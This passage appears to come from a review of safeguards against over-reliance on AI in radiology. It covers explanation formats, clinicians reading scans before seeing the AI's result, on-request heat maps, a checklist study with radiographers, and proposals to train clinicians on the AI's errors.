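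A proper test would keep the AI results the same and vary the explanation across at least two kinds of decision. For instance, radiologists could search for lung nodules and judge whether they are cancerous, with boxes in some cases and similar images in others. Under the framework, boxes should work better for the search and similar images for the judgement. Without such an experiment, the case for showing location in search tasks is reasonable, but the case for examples in classification is mostly theoretical.

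### Reading first, marks on request and training on errors

Some safeguards change how clinicians use the AI without changing the explanation. The best known is to have clinicians give their own reading before they see the AI's result. Fok and Weld note that people who see an explanation before forming a view tend to stay close to the AI's answer. They call such safeguards cognitive forcing because the safeguards make people think before accepting advice, though this takes more time and effort.

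Reading the scan before seeing the AI's advice can also make useful advice less effective. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software whose suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but had little effect afterwards. The radiologists in the PET-CT study, who gave their own stage first, almost never changed it after seeing an explanation. This fits the earlier finding that clinicians who answer first often reject correct advice.

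Showing marks only on request keeps the image clear, but it has not improved accuracy where researchers have tried it. In the 2023 mammography pilot described above, radiologists often opened the heat map but made no fewer errors. Fok and Weld add that interactive explanations take longer to use and can strengthen existing biases. A clinician who agrees with a wrong result also has little reason to ask for an explanation that might reveal the error.

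McLaughlin, McFadden and colleagues (2024) tested a different safeguard, a checklist, in *An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation*. Fourteen radiographers interpreted five bone and joint examinations with heat maps from a real AI model. They then reread the same examinations with a checklist that reminded them to inspect the bones, joints and soft tissues and to consider the AI's feedback.

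The radiographers were right in 51 of 70 readings without the checklist and in 47 with it, a difference that was not significant. Three radiographers did worse with the checklist and none did better, yet nine of the 14 rated it as more useful than the AI.

The researchers chose only examinations that the AI diagnosed correctly, although it was right on just 57% of the wider set. The experiment could therefore show whether the checklist made people doubt correct advice, but not whether it helped them catch incorrect advice, which is its main purpose.

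Even less evidence supports training clinicians on the AI's mistakes. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, recommends that trainees discuss cases where the algorithm failed and learn which patients and images it handles badly. Wu also wants them to read some images without AI, because trainees who always use it may never learn to recognise its errors. These are proposals, and Wu calls for research on their effects. Repeating Agarwal and colleagues' experiment with feedback on each practice case, including the AI's errors, would show whether this kind of training works.
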